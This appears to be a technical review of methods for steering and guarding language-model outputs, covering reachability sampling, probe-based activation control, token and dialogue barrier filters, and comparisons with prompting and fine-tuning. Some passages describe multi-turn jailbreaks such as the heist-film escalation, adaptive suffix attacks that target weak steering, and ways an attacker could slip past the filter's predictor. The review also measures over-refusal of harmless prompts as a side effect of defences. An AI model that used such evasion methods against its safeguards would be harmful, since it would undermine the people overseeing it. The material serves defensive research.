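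A formality score can take any value from 0 to 1, but a model that produces a limited number of tokens has only finitely many possible answers, so no sample could show that every value is reachable. GenCtrl therefore divides the range into N bins and accepts an error of γ. With γ = 0.1, formality has 10 bins. Measurements with a few distinct values, such as "even" and "odd", need no bins.

To estimate the reachable set for one initial text, GenCtrl draws m inputs, runs the dialogues and records which outcomes appear. A bin of outcomes counts as reachable if at least a share p of the sampled inputs lead to it, so the method ignores rarer outcomes.

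#### How many samples are enough

Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample finds every bin whose share is p or more, provided that

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

A single input misses a given reachable bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent inputs all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The probability of missing at least one of N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m, which the formula makes at most δ.

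For formality, N = 10. If δ and p are both 0.05, the formula gives

m ≥ log(0.005) / log(0.95) = 5.298 / 0.0513 ≈ 103.3

so 104 dialogues are enough. Any one bin with a 5 per cent share then escapes the sample with probability 0.0048, and the total over ten bins is at most 0.048. Lowering p to 0.001 raises the requirement to 5,296 dialogues, while raising N to 100 at the original p raises it only to 149.

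The theorem requires independent samples and a measurement with a finite range, but makes no assumptions about the model's architecture, smoothness or linearity. It therefore avoids the assumptions that weaken the proofs for barrier functions and PID steering. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 scored answers to approximate the true distribution. In 200 repetitions, samples of 104 achieved the guaranteed 95 per cent confidence, and about 40 would have been enough in that case.

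#### From one initial text to many

To estimate what is controllable, GenCtrl draws k initial texts, estimates a reachable set for each and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all of them. The target is the *α-controllable set*, which contains the outcomes reachable from at least a share 1 − α of initial texts. Theorem 2 gives the number of initial texts as

k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated error from wrongly included outcomes and δ_C is the permitted probability of exceeding it. The experiments use α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. If the allowance for failure is split about evenly between the two theorems, a measurement with ten bins needs 64 initial texts with 198 dialogues each, or 12,672 dialogues in total.

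The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap because it assumes that each sampled set contains only outcomes with a share of at least p, which Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee. Suppose an outcome has a share of 5 per cent from half of the initial texts and 4 per cent from the other half. With p = 0.05, it is reachable from only half of them and doesn't belong in the α-controllable set. Yet 198 samples almost always include it, so it remains after all 64 comparisons about 99 per cent of the time. In practice this error is mild, because inputs lead to the outcome from every initial text, though from half of them slightly less often than the threshold requires.

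The estimate can also leave out outcomes that belong in the set, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never does. This error matters more for interpreting the results. When α = 0.1, an outcome reachable from 95 per cent of initial texts belongs in the set, but the chance that it appears for all 64 sampled texts is 0.95^64, or about 4 per cent. A finding that a model is "not controllable" may therefore mean that some outcomes could not be reached from a few of the initial texts, so it is less convincing than a finding that the model is controllable.

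### What GenCtrl found

The main text experiments use SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote conversation openings to serve as initial texts. The simulated user then asked for a value drawn at random, such as a story that is 25.65 per cent formal, and after each wrong answer reported the score and asked again. In the 5-shot version, the request included five worked examples. The table gives the share of the range that was controllable with five examples after five turns:

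| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | not all | 100% | 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | not all | 100% | not all |

Without examples, no model was fully controllable for formality within five turns. Success on one task didn't predict success on another. For example, Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality but not the choice between even and odd numbers, which people find trivial.

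The figures for word length may understate what the models can do. With γ = 0.1, the word-length range has 80 bins. A model that followed every request perfectly would put 1.25 per cent of its answers in each bin, which is below the experiments' threshold of p = 0.05, so Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that the sample will include answers from any of them.

Coverage of the formality range rose with model size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by 0.33.

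The dialogues are closed-loop because the user reports the measured error at every turn, but the error often persisted. When the user asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31 per cent formality, its first answer scored 99.72. Its next four attempts, all variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location", stayed near 99.6. When the target was 25.65 per cent, the same model went from 12.27 to 25.24 in one step.

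Cheng and colleagues also tested image generators. The best, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects when asked for between 0 and 20. They describe colour saturation inconsistently, calling it uncontrollable in the main text but reporting in a caption that FLUX-s and SDXL reached the whole range, with a correlation below 0.1 between requested and actual saturation. Both descriptions make sense under different definitions. A generator that ignores the request and varies its output at random can reach every value, but a user can't choose which one appears. GenCtrl therefore reports the match between request and result separately from coverage.

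### How this differs from a theorem about activations

LiSeCo's theorem holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones, but it bounds only a probe's score at one layer. GenCtrl measures the finished output. Its guarantee applies directly to the text's length when the target is a character count, but when the target is formality, it applies to a classifier's score, which can be wrong.

GenCtrl's guarantee is statistical and applies only to the distributions the researcher sampled. Cheng and colleagues state that it doesn't transfer to a different input distribution, set of initial texts or readout. "Unreachable" means that less than a fraction p of the sampled inputs led to the outcome.

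This limitation matters most for safety. Suppose a researcher sorts answers into harmful and harmless and sees no harmful answer in 10,000 dialogues from one initial text. By Theorem 1, the researcher can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 2,700 sampled inputs produce a harmful answer. An adversary needs only one such input and doesn't draw it at random. Bhargava and colleagues, for example, used optimisation to find prompts that make an improbable token the most probable. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 prompts of four tokens, so random sampling would almost never find the few that do this.

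A researcher could instead draw inputs from an attack algorithm, and Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as a possible use. The guarantee would then cover attacks of that kind, but not attacks from a new algorithm or from an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### What low controllability would mean for activation steering

LiSeCo and BarrierSteer let the controller add any vector to an activation, so every activation at that layer is reachable by assumption. GenCtrl states that its method can assess activation steering, but it tests only prompts. Steering can produce activations that the layers would not compute from any prompt, so low coverage with prompts doesn't imply low coverage with steering.

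In practice, the choice of activation change is also limited, because large changes damage the text. ODESteer moves every activation a fixed distance, and CLABS either adds one fixed vector or adds nothing. Suppose a user wants a toxicity score of 0.1, but for some prompts the strongest change that leaves the text fluent lowers it only to 0.3. Better gains or a longer plan would not help with those prompts. The designer would need to use a different direction or layer, or change the model's weights.

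None of the controllers would necessarily reveal that a target is unreachable. LiSeCo would still keep the probe's score within its limit. A PID controller with an integral term would keep increasing its input, and a linear quadratic regulator would balance the size of the input against the remaining error. The robot arm that Babu and colleagues steered may be an example. Even holding the input at its maximum left the arm far below its target speed, so the PID gains were probably not the main obstacle.

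GenCtrl could directly test whether steering can reach a target by sampling steering strengths or vectors as inputs and scoring the resulting text. This could help explain why LiSeCo left some text toxic even at extreme settings. If none of the sampled changes produced an acceptable score from the same prompt, then probably no permitted change could remove the toxicity. If some did but LiSeCo had not chosen them, the fault would more likely be in the probe or in the rule that computes the correction.

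## Experiments on whether bounded activations give bounded text

LiSeCo's theorem bounds the score that a probe gives an activation at one layer. Users care about the text, which the model produces only after running the remaining layers and sampling perhaps a hundred tokens. Cheng and Amo Alonso state a condition under which the probe's score would determine the text's score, and they measured how closely the two scores match when the condition fails. Other researchers avoid this problem by placing the barrier on the next token or on the conversation.

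### The condition for closing the gap

The condition, given in Theorem C.1 of the LiSeCo paper, is that the probe's score for an activation always equals the score of the resulting output. The main text requires this at every reachable activation, while the proof requires it at every vector in the activation space. The paper concludes that the outputs then cover the whole acceptable range. Its argument supports only the claim that they stay inside that range, which is enough for a safety limit.

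Cheng and Amo Alonso concede that this rarely holds in practice, since a linear probe's score would have to equal the text scorer's score of the model's output at every activation. An approximate match would still be useful. If the two scores differ by at most ε at every activation the controller can produce, keeping the probe's score at or below 0.005 keeps the output's score at or below 0.005 + ε. But ε is the largest error, not the average, so a probe that misclassifies one activation in ten may have an ε of almost 1, which would make the bound useless.

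The condition also has a consequence that an experiment can check. If it held at some layer, one correction at that layer in each pass would be enough, and corrections at other layers would add nothing. In the English-to-Spanish task, Cheng and Amo Alonso varied the layers they corrected and recorded the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a separate language classifier:

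| Layers corrected | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.467 |
| Middle only | 0.783 | 0.456 | 0.574 |
| Last only | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.803 | 0.456 | 0.763 |
| All from layer 8 on | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.988 |
| All | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.975 |

Correcting any single layer had far less effect than correcting many, so the condition fails at every layer tested alone. Surprisingly, correcting the last layer had the smallest effect in every model, even though no later layer can undo the correction. This is probably because the probes learned to classify the text so far, while the last layer's activation mostly determines the next token.

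The best choice of layers also depends on the model. Correcting the early layers as well was the choice that harmed Mistral's text most, and it almost doubled the perplexity of Llama's output. But it left Gemma's perplexity about the same and made Gemma's output more Spanish.

### How closely the text followed the setting

The main experiments used the same three models and three tasks: reducing toxicity, reducing negative sentiment and switching from English to Spanish. They used the probes described earlier, which were about 90 per cent accurate for toxicity, 80 per cent for sentiment and nearly 100 per cent for language. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the sentiment probes on about 24,000 film reviews, tweets and customer reviews, and the language probes on about 1,600 sentences.

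Each test prompt was the first ten words of a text from the same datasets. For toxicity and sentiment, they kept only harmless prompts and balanced them so that the unaltered model had continued half of them in a toxic or negative way. This left 500 sentiment prompts and 160 to 186 toxicity prompts per model. The language task had 200 prompts. The controlled models wrote up to 100 tokens for each prompt, with corrections at every layer from layer 8 on.

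The first experiment tested whether the activations stayed within the set range. The targets ran from 0.01 to 0.99, with a tolerance of 0.01 on either side. In every model and task, the probes scored the corrected activations inside the range. Because the same probes had supplied the corrections, the theorem already implied this result, so it confirms only that the code implements the formula correctly.

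In the second test, which examined the text, the share of toxic, negative or English output fell with the target in all three models. At the extreme targets, the change was clearly larger than the statistical error. However, the share did not equal the target. It covered the full range from 0 to 1 only in the language task, with a narrower range for sentiment and the narrowest for toxicity. Some toxic and negative text remained even at the lowest targets.

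Cheng and Amo Alonso considered whether the training labels explain these differences. The language and toxicity labels are both close to all-or-nothing, yet language was the easiest attribute to control and toxicity the hardest, so the form of the labels can't be the reason.

A user can therefore turn LiSeCo's setting up or down and expect the text to move in the right direction, but has to measure the text to find out how far. Even if the average toxicity score matched the setting exactly, individual texts could far exceed it, because the scores cluster near 0 and 1. For example, if 30 per cent of the outputs score 0.99 and the rest score 0.01, the average is 0.30.

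#### The comparison with other methods

At a range of 0 to 0.005, LiSeCo switched the language better than Activation Addition, the rescaling variant of Mean-AcT, and instructions to a chat version of the model, and its text had the lowest perplexity. On negative sentiment, it did about as well as the Mean-AcT variant and better than the other two. When the unaltered model would have written something harmless, LiSeCo largely preserved the text's scores, because its correction is zero whenever the probe's score is acceptable. The other methods always intervened, and several of them made such texts less natural.

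Activation Addition may have been a weak baseline. Cheng and Amo Alonso applied it only at the first token position. They report that strengths of 1 and above made the models repeat tokens, but the best setting they found had a strength of 1.

The selection of prompts may also exaggerate the benefit of every method. Suppose a prompt leads to toxic text in half of all runs. It enters the "toxic" half of the test set only if its selection run was toxic, but a new run would be harmless half the time even without any control. If the uncontrolled results come from the selection runs, part of the measured improvement comes from rerunning the prompts. The effect is probably small, because the models sampled only from their most probable tokens. It doesn't affect the trend across LiSeCo's settings, which all used the same prompts.

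### Unfamiliar prompts

To test the probes outside their training data, Cheng and Amo Alonso kept the language probes and the range of 0 to 0.005, and gave each model 100 English prompts from each of three new sources. The table shows the average probability of Spanish:

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
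| European Parliament debates | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The theorem held in all twelve cases, since it covers any activation, but the text met the constraint in only some of them. Llama and Mistral fell slightly short only on code, where they wrote the comments in Spanish. Gemma fell short by more on each source. It is also the smallest of the three models, so either its size or its architecture could explain the difference.

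When Gemma made errors, it often wrote Portuguese, French or another Romance language. Given a list of numbers in code, for example, it added comments in Portuguese. The probes were trained only to tell English from Spanish, not Spanish from Portuguese, so an activation that leads to Portuguese can be well within the "not English" side of the boundary. In that case, the controller meets its constraint exactly even though the output is in the wrong language.

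A toxicity probe could fail in the same way. If its training comments contain insults and threats but no polite incitement, the allowed region may include activations that lead to polite incitement.

### Why the text can escape the bound

Probe error is the most obvious cause, and the accuracy figures probably understate it. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained and tested each probe on the last token of a complete text. During generation, the controller applies the probe to every new token, and most of these are in the middle of a sentence. The probe also has to classify activations that earlier corrections have already changed, and the test data included no such activations.

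A probe can also be accurate without giving the controller any influence over the output. Suppose two components of an activation both equal the toxicity of the text whenever the text is ordinary, but the later layers use only the second component. A probe with weights (1, 0) predicts toxicity perfectly. If the activation is (1, 1) and the target is 0, the shortest correction for this probe changes the activation to (0, 1), which satisfies the probe but leaves the output as toxic as before. A probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) is just as accurate, and its correction changes the activation to (0, 0), which removes the toxicity. We can't tell the two probes apart by their accuracy on ordinary text, because the two components never differ there. This may be part of what Cheng and Amo Alonso observed when they concluded that a readable attribute need not be exactly controllable.

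Later layers can also weaken a correction, but correcting only the last layer gave poor results too, which suggests that this weakening is only part of the problem.

Each randomly sampled token adds a risk that the text turns toxic. If that risk were 0.1 per cent per token, a text of 100 tokens would turn toxic 9.5 per cent of the time. The LiSeCo experiments sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together held 30 per cent of the probability, so unlucky draws probably explain little of the toxicity that remained. They would matter more in a product that samples from a wider range of tokens.

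Cheng and Amo Alonso observed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and they recommend it for prevention rather than repair. The controller corrects the token being generated, but attention also brings in information from the prompt's earlier tokens, which the controller has not changed. The toxicity and sentiment results don't measure this weakness because Cheng and Amo Alonso had removed the toxic and negative prompts from those tests.

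### Probes under attack, and statistical bounds on their error

None of the LiSeCo experiments included an adversary. An attacker who knows the probe would look for a prompt whose activations the probe accepts but whose answer is harmful. If the attacker found one, the controller would leave the activations unchanged, and the theorem would still hold despite the harmful answer.

Few researchers have tested activation controllers against attacks optimised for them. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports one such test on its learned barriers, and *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports two on its method, which steers activations along the gradient of a learned function. Both of these attacks use greedy coordinate gradient to search for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. The first runs the search with the steering switched on. The second can also use the learned function, and looks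 for strings at which its gradient is small, so that the steering is weak.

Both attacks succeeded more often than attacks that ignored the steering but less often than attacks on the unprotected model, so the defence still partly worked against an attacker who knew about it. The second attack would have to be different for a linear probe, because a linear probe's gradient has the same direction everywhere. The attacker would have to aim for harmful answers inside the allowed region.

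A statistical bound on a probe's error is easy to obtain for ordinary text. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested each toxicity probe on about 6,000 examples. If a probe was wrong on 10 per cent of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a true error rate of at most

0.10 + √(ln 20 / (2 × 6,000)) ≈ 0.116

with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound assumes that new activations come from the same distribution as the test examples. Steering breaks this assumption, since it moves every activation that was over the limit onto the boundary, and so does an attacker who picks the prompts.

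Sampling the steered text directly, as GenCtrl does with prompted text, avoids the first problem but not the second. If a designer draws 300 prompts at random from the intended use and finds no toxic answers, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of answers in that use are toxic.

### A barrier on the next token

The alternative is to bound the text's score directly, as Miyaoka and Inoue did in 2024 with CBF-LLM, a filter between the model's prediction and the choice of the next token. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe the filter as removing undesirable words so that the text stays within a limit such as a toxicity threshold. The filter doesn't change the model's activations or weights.

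A barrier condition for tokens compares the text before and after each candidate. Let b be the distance between the text's score and the limit, so that b is negative for an unacceptable text. The filter accepts a token only if

b(text with token) ≥ (1 − α) b(text)

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose b is 0.5, α is 0.2 and four candidates would change b to 0.45, 0.38, 0.1 and −0.2. The condition requires at least 0.4, so only the first candidate passes. With α = 1, the filter would reject only the last. A small α stops the text from approaching the limit quickly, at the price of rejecting more harmless words.

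If a text starts within the limit, such a filter guarantees that it stays there, which no activation controller guarantees. The model draws each token only from the accepted candidates, so neither later layers nor random sampling can push b below zero.

The first of two remaining requirements is that the scorer must be accurate, even on unfinished text. A story might contain the sentence "'You are an idiot' was the last thing he said to her." After the fourth word, the sentence so far is only an insult, so the filter may block it even though the full sentence is harmless.

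Second, at least one candidate must pass at every step. The filter checks only one token ahead, so it can accept a series of words that leaves no acceptable way to continue. It must then stop, go back or accept a token that fails the condition. Checking every candidate in a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would also take 65,536 runs of the scorer for each token of text, so a practical filter would have to check only the most probable candidates.

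### A barrier on the conversation

A harmful exchange can consist of questions that each look innocent. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks first about the appeal of heist films, then about how the characters plan and escape, and finally for an outline of such a plan. The paper therefore treats the whole dialogue as the system, with one step per turn, and adds a filter that can block a query before it reaches the model.

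They convert each query and answer into a vector with an existing sentence-embedding model. A small network f updates a hidden state x from turn to turn,

x_k = f(x_(k−1), u_k)

where u_k is the vector for the user's query, and a second network learns to predict the vector for the model's answer. The state begins at zero and summarises the conversation so far. It is separate from the language model's activations, so the filter also works with models whose internals are not public.

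A third network predicts how a judge, GPT-4o, would rate the answer on a scale from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. The filter's score is

h(x_(k−1), u_k) = probability of a 5 − highest probability of any other rating

If the network assigns a probability of 0.40 to a rating of 5 and 0.35 to a rating of 3, h is 0.05. The filter blocks a query when h + η is at least zero. The threshold η is a safety margin, like the one Singh and colleagues add in the continuous-time model.

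#### The theorem and the filter

The *neural barrier function* is the highest value of h + η over all queries that could plausibly come next. Unlike the earlier barriers, it is negative when the state is safe. Theorem 4.2 states that the conversation stays safe if two conditions hold at every turn:

- No plausible query can draw an unsafe answer now.
- No plausible query can lead to a state from which the following query draws one.

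The proof's step from a predicted safe rating to a safe answer is valid only if the network never errs. The available evidence suggests that it does err, and that its accuracy depends on the data. The filter's F1 score for detecting harmful prompts was 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.57 on another. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Nobody can list all plausible queries either, so Hu and colleagues assume that the attacks in their data contain the worst query at each turn. This lets them check the two conditions on recorded conversations. They describe this check as empirical.

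In use, however, the filter doesn't depend on the theorem. It scores only the query it has received and can always block it, so every query that passes has an acceptable predicted score, whatever else the attacker might have asked. This is an advantage over a token filter, which has to find some way to continue the sentence. But the guarantee covers only a prediction about an answer that the model has not yet written. The answer itself may still be unacceptable, because the prediction may differ from the judge's rating and the judge may be wrong about the text.

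Looking ahead does help during training. One part of the training penalises states from which the next query would be unsafe. On GPT-3.5-turbo, adding this penalty cut the success rate of the ActorAttack attack from 38.5 to 13.5 per cent, and that of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, from 55.5 to 43.0 per cent.

#### What the filter prevented and what it cost

Hu and colleagues trained the networks on attacks against GPT-3.5-turbo and tested the filter with 200 harmful goals. The first three rows give attack success rates, and the last gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

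| | Llama-3-8B, no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 | Phi-4, no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 40.5% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Crescendo | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% | 15.5% |
| Opposite-day | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% | 27.5% | 12.0% |
| MMLU | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 56.1% |

The filter transferred to models it was not trained on. With η = 0.001, it reduced ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o from 60.0 to 3.5 per cent and Crescendo's from 56.5 to 26.0 per cent. Even without ActorAttack and Opposite-day in its training data, the filter held their success rates to between 15.0 and 17.5 per cent on the two models in the table.

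The stricter threshold lowered MMLU scores by about 20 percentage points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the filter blocking general-knowledge questions asked without context. If blocked questions count as wrong and the filter blocks easy and hard ones equally often, it blocked roughly 29 per cent of the questions for both models. Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in the XSTest benchmark rose much less, from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

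A threshold of 0.001 has a surprisingly large effect, given that h can range from −1 to 1. The six queries in the heist conversation scored −0.557, −0.623, −0.001, −0.001, −0.217 and 0.0002. The score for the question about how film characters plan their heists was only about 0.001 away from the score for the request for a plan, which the filter blocked. The training penalty stops once a safe query's score falls below zero, so it does little to push scores lower. The margin is therefore a poor measure of safety here, and a small error in h can move many queries across the limit in either direction.

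#### A test by other researchers

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with η = 0, seven attacks and 120 harmful goals. They propose a competing defence, so they had no stake in a good result for the filter. These are their attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
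| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% |

The two studies agree on the attacks they both tested. At η = 0, the filter stopped about a fifth of the Crescendo attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and most such ActorAttacks. The high average in the second study comes mainly from attacks that Hu and colleagues had not tried. The stricter threshold would probably have lowered that average, but with the loss seen on MMLU.

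Miah and colleagues conclude that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack and fails on others. Whether an attack was in the training data doesn't explain the difference, since the filter is weak against Crescendo, which the original training data included, and strong against ICON, which it didn't. This comparison assumes that the second study used the original networks.

Persistence may better explain some of the failures. X-Teaming uses several cooperating programs to plan the attack, carry it out and check the answers. If each new wording of a request had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing the filter, at least one of six attempts would pass 47 per cent of the time. Miah and colleagues found that the filter multiplied the attacker's effort per successful attack by 31 for ICON, but only by 1.2 for X-Teaming and 1.1 for Chain-of-Attacks.

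None of these seven attacks used the filter's score to search for queries that pass. Hu and colleagues expect that attackers may develop methods aimed at the barrier. Such an attacker could run the same public embedding model and would only need to find a query whose predicted rating is wrong.

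## Experiments comparing control methods with steering vectors, prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can write an instruction, fine-tune the model or add a fixed steering vector. These methods are all simpler than running a controller, so a controller is worth using only if it works better, uses fewer resources or provides a guarantee the developer needs. Most of the evidence on performance and resource use comes from the researchers who designed the controllers. BarrierSteer makes the broadest comparison, which includes prompting and adapter training as well as other activation methods.

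### BarrierSteer against six other defences

Tran and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They trained the barriers on 320 requests and tested them on 80 others, using nine attack methods. These ranged from the plain request and handwritten jailbreak prompts to strings optimised by an algorithm. The training data excluded a tenth method, Adaptive Attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model.

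Besides SaP, Activation Addition and Directional Ablation, the comparison includes three defences of other kinds:

- Self-Reminder is a prompting method that puts safety reminders before and after the user's prompt.
- Circuit Breaker trains low-rank adapters that redirect the activations associated with harmful answers.
- ReFT-r1 edits activations along a single direction, which it learns from labelled examples instead of computing it as a difference of means.

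In each cell below, the first figure is the average success rate of the nine static attacks and the second is the success rate of the adaptive attack, both in per cent:

| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 / 70 | 51.2 / 74 | 6.1 / 72 | 23.9 / 62 |
| Self-Reminder | 12.9 / 66 | 20.3 / 74 | 3.2 / 2 | 9.1 / 40 |
| Circuit Breaker | 9.9 / 56 | 30.2 / 66 | 6.7 / 68 | 23.9 / 49 |
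| Activation Addition | 19.0 / 62 | 51.3 / 78 | 6.5 / 70 | 19.1 / 58 |
| Directional Ablation | 13.6 / 32 | 51.8 / 80 | 3.2 / 80 | 17.0 / 60 |
| ReFT-r1 | 12.3 / 65 | 37.6 / 68 | 3.4 / 36 | 4.2 / 49 |
| SaP | 8.0 / 67 | 23.9 / 70 | 6.9 / 76 | 5.4 / 63 |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0 / 53 | 0.8 / 20 | 1.3 / 2 | 0.7 / 25 |

BarrierSteer had the lowest static attack success rate on every model. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the rate from 19.50 to 0.00 per cent. But its barriers were trained on answers to the same nine attacks used in the test. Only the requests were new, so the near-zero rates may not hold for a new kind of attack. The other learned defences used the same training data, which makes the ranking fairer.

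The adaptive attack is harder to defend against. On Gemma-2-9B, BarrierSteer reduced its success rate only from 70 to 53 per cent, and the result varied by 23 points between training runs. With Directional Ablation, the rate was 32 per cent. BarrierSteer had the lowest rate on the other three models, but the attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time on Ministral-8B and a quarter on Qwen2-1.5B. The single-run rates are all even percentages, which suggests that the test had 50 requests. A rate near 50 per cent would then have a standard error of about 7 points, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better.

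Prompting nearly matched BarrierSteer on one model, Llama2-7B, where Self-Reminder cut the adaptive attack success rate to 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for BarrierSteer. On Ministral-8B, Self-Reminder cut the static attack success rate by more than half but had no effect on the adaptive attack.

#### Refusals and arithmetic

A defence can also reduce attack success by making the model refuse more often or write worse answers. Tran and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts with XSTest and arithmetic with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless prompts refused, and the second is GSM8K accuracy, both in per cent:

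| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 / 74.2 | 20.4 / 64.2 | 41.6 / 20.9 | 27.6 / 24.9 |
| Self-Reminder | 38.8 / 72.8 | 22.0 / 67.6 | 68.0 / 9.6 | 36.4 / 31.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 34.5 / 73.4 | 16.3 / 64.9 | 42.4 / 20.9 | 26.5 / 26.7 |
| Activation Addition | 31.2 / 73.7 | 17.2 / 65.1 | 41.6 / 21.3 | 32.0 / 12.4 |
| Directional Ablation | 43.2 / 49.5 | 17.2 / 64.1 | 48.8 / 19.9 | 34.8 / 13.1 |
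| ReFT-r1 | 36.8 / 73.7 | 15.2 / 65.3 | 47.3 / 21.6 | 76.9 / 22.9 |
| SaP | 33.3 / 73.7 | 15.6 / 64.7 | 38.7 / 20.9 | 29.5 / 12.6 |
| BarrierSteer | 32.0 / 73.7 | 21.0 / 62.6 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 29.4 / 13.0 |

The rival methods' strong results came with side effects. Self-Reminder stopped the adaptive attack on Llama2-7B, but the model then refused 68 per cent of harmless prompts and solved fewer than half as many arithmetic problems as before. Directional Ablation did well against the adaptive attack on Gemma-2-9B, but the model's GSM8K score fell by 25 points. BarrierSteer's side effects were small on three of the models.

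The exception is Qwen2-1.5B, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 24.94 to 12.95 per cent. Tran and colleagues describe GSM8K performance as maintained, which isn't true for this model. SaP, Activation Addition and Directional Ablation reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, though they change activations in very different ways. Reducing BarrierSteer's strength to a tenth didn't restore the score. The cause may therefore be something the four tests shared, such as the code that ran the model, rather than the corrections themselves.

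#### Steering strength

The rate α in the barrier condition sets the strength of BarrierSteer's corrections. These are results for Qwen2-1.5B, in per cent:

| α | Adaptive attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 |
| 0.001 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

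Static attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time at every setting, so their success rate doesn't help a designer choose α. Under the adaptive attack, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the success rate but doubled the number of harmless prompts refused. At α = 1, the adaptive attack almost always failed, but the model refused three-quarters of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell by a third.

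#### Running time and the source of the gains

BarrierSteer added 2.40 milliseconds for each token it corrected, compared with 190.67 for SaP with its usual 100 gradient steps. Over 100 corrected tokens, that adds up to about a quarter of a second for BarrierSteer and 19 seconds for SaP. But SaP still took 139.97 milliseconds with a single gradient step, so most of its delay didn't come from the number of steps. A faster implementation might narrow the gap considerably.

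Part of BarrierSteer's advantage comes from its curved boundaries. In a separate test, Tran and colleagues combined 14 barriers for 14 categories of harm and reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.77 to 0.86 per cent. Replacing the neural networks with linear probes, which have flat boundaries, achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction and left 2.89 per cent of answers harmful. Using the learned barriers only to decide when to apply Activation Addition or Directional Ablation worked much less well, so the direction and size of the correction also matter.

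### Toxicity and fluency

The toxicity tests of PID Steering, Activation-LQR and ODESteer use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to toxic continuations. The papers use different models and scoring methods, so toxicity figures can be compared only within a paper.

Nguyen and colleagues added integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT and called the result PID-AcT. Comparing the two methods therefore isolates what the extra terms contribute:

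| | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by language-model judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.23% | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| PID-AcT | 0.51% | 2.90% | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 5.09% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| PID-AcT | 0.72% | 4.36% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

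Mean-AcT, which has only the proportional term, already achieved most of the improvement. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the integral and derivative terms lowered toxicity by another 0.17 points, which is less than the typical variation of about 0.21 between runs. PID-AcT cut toxicity about eightfold on both models as measured by the classifier, but 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama as measured by the language-model judge.

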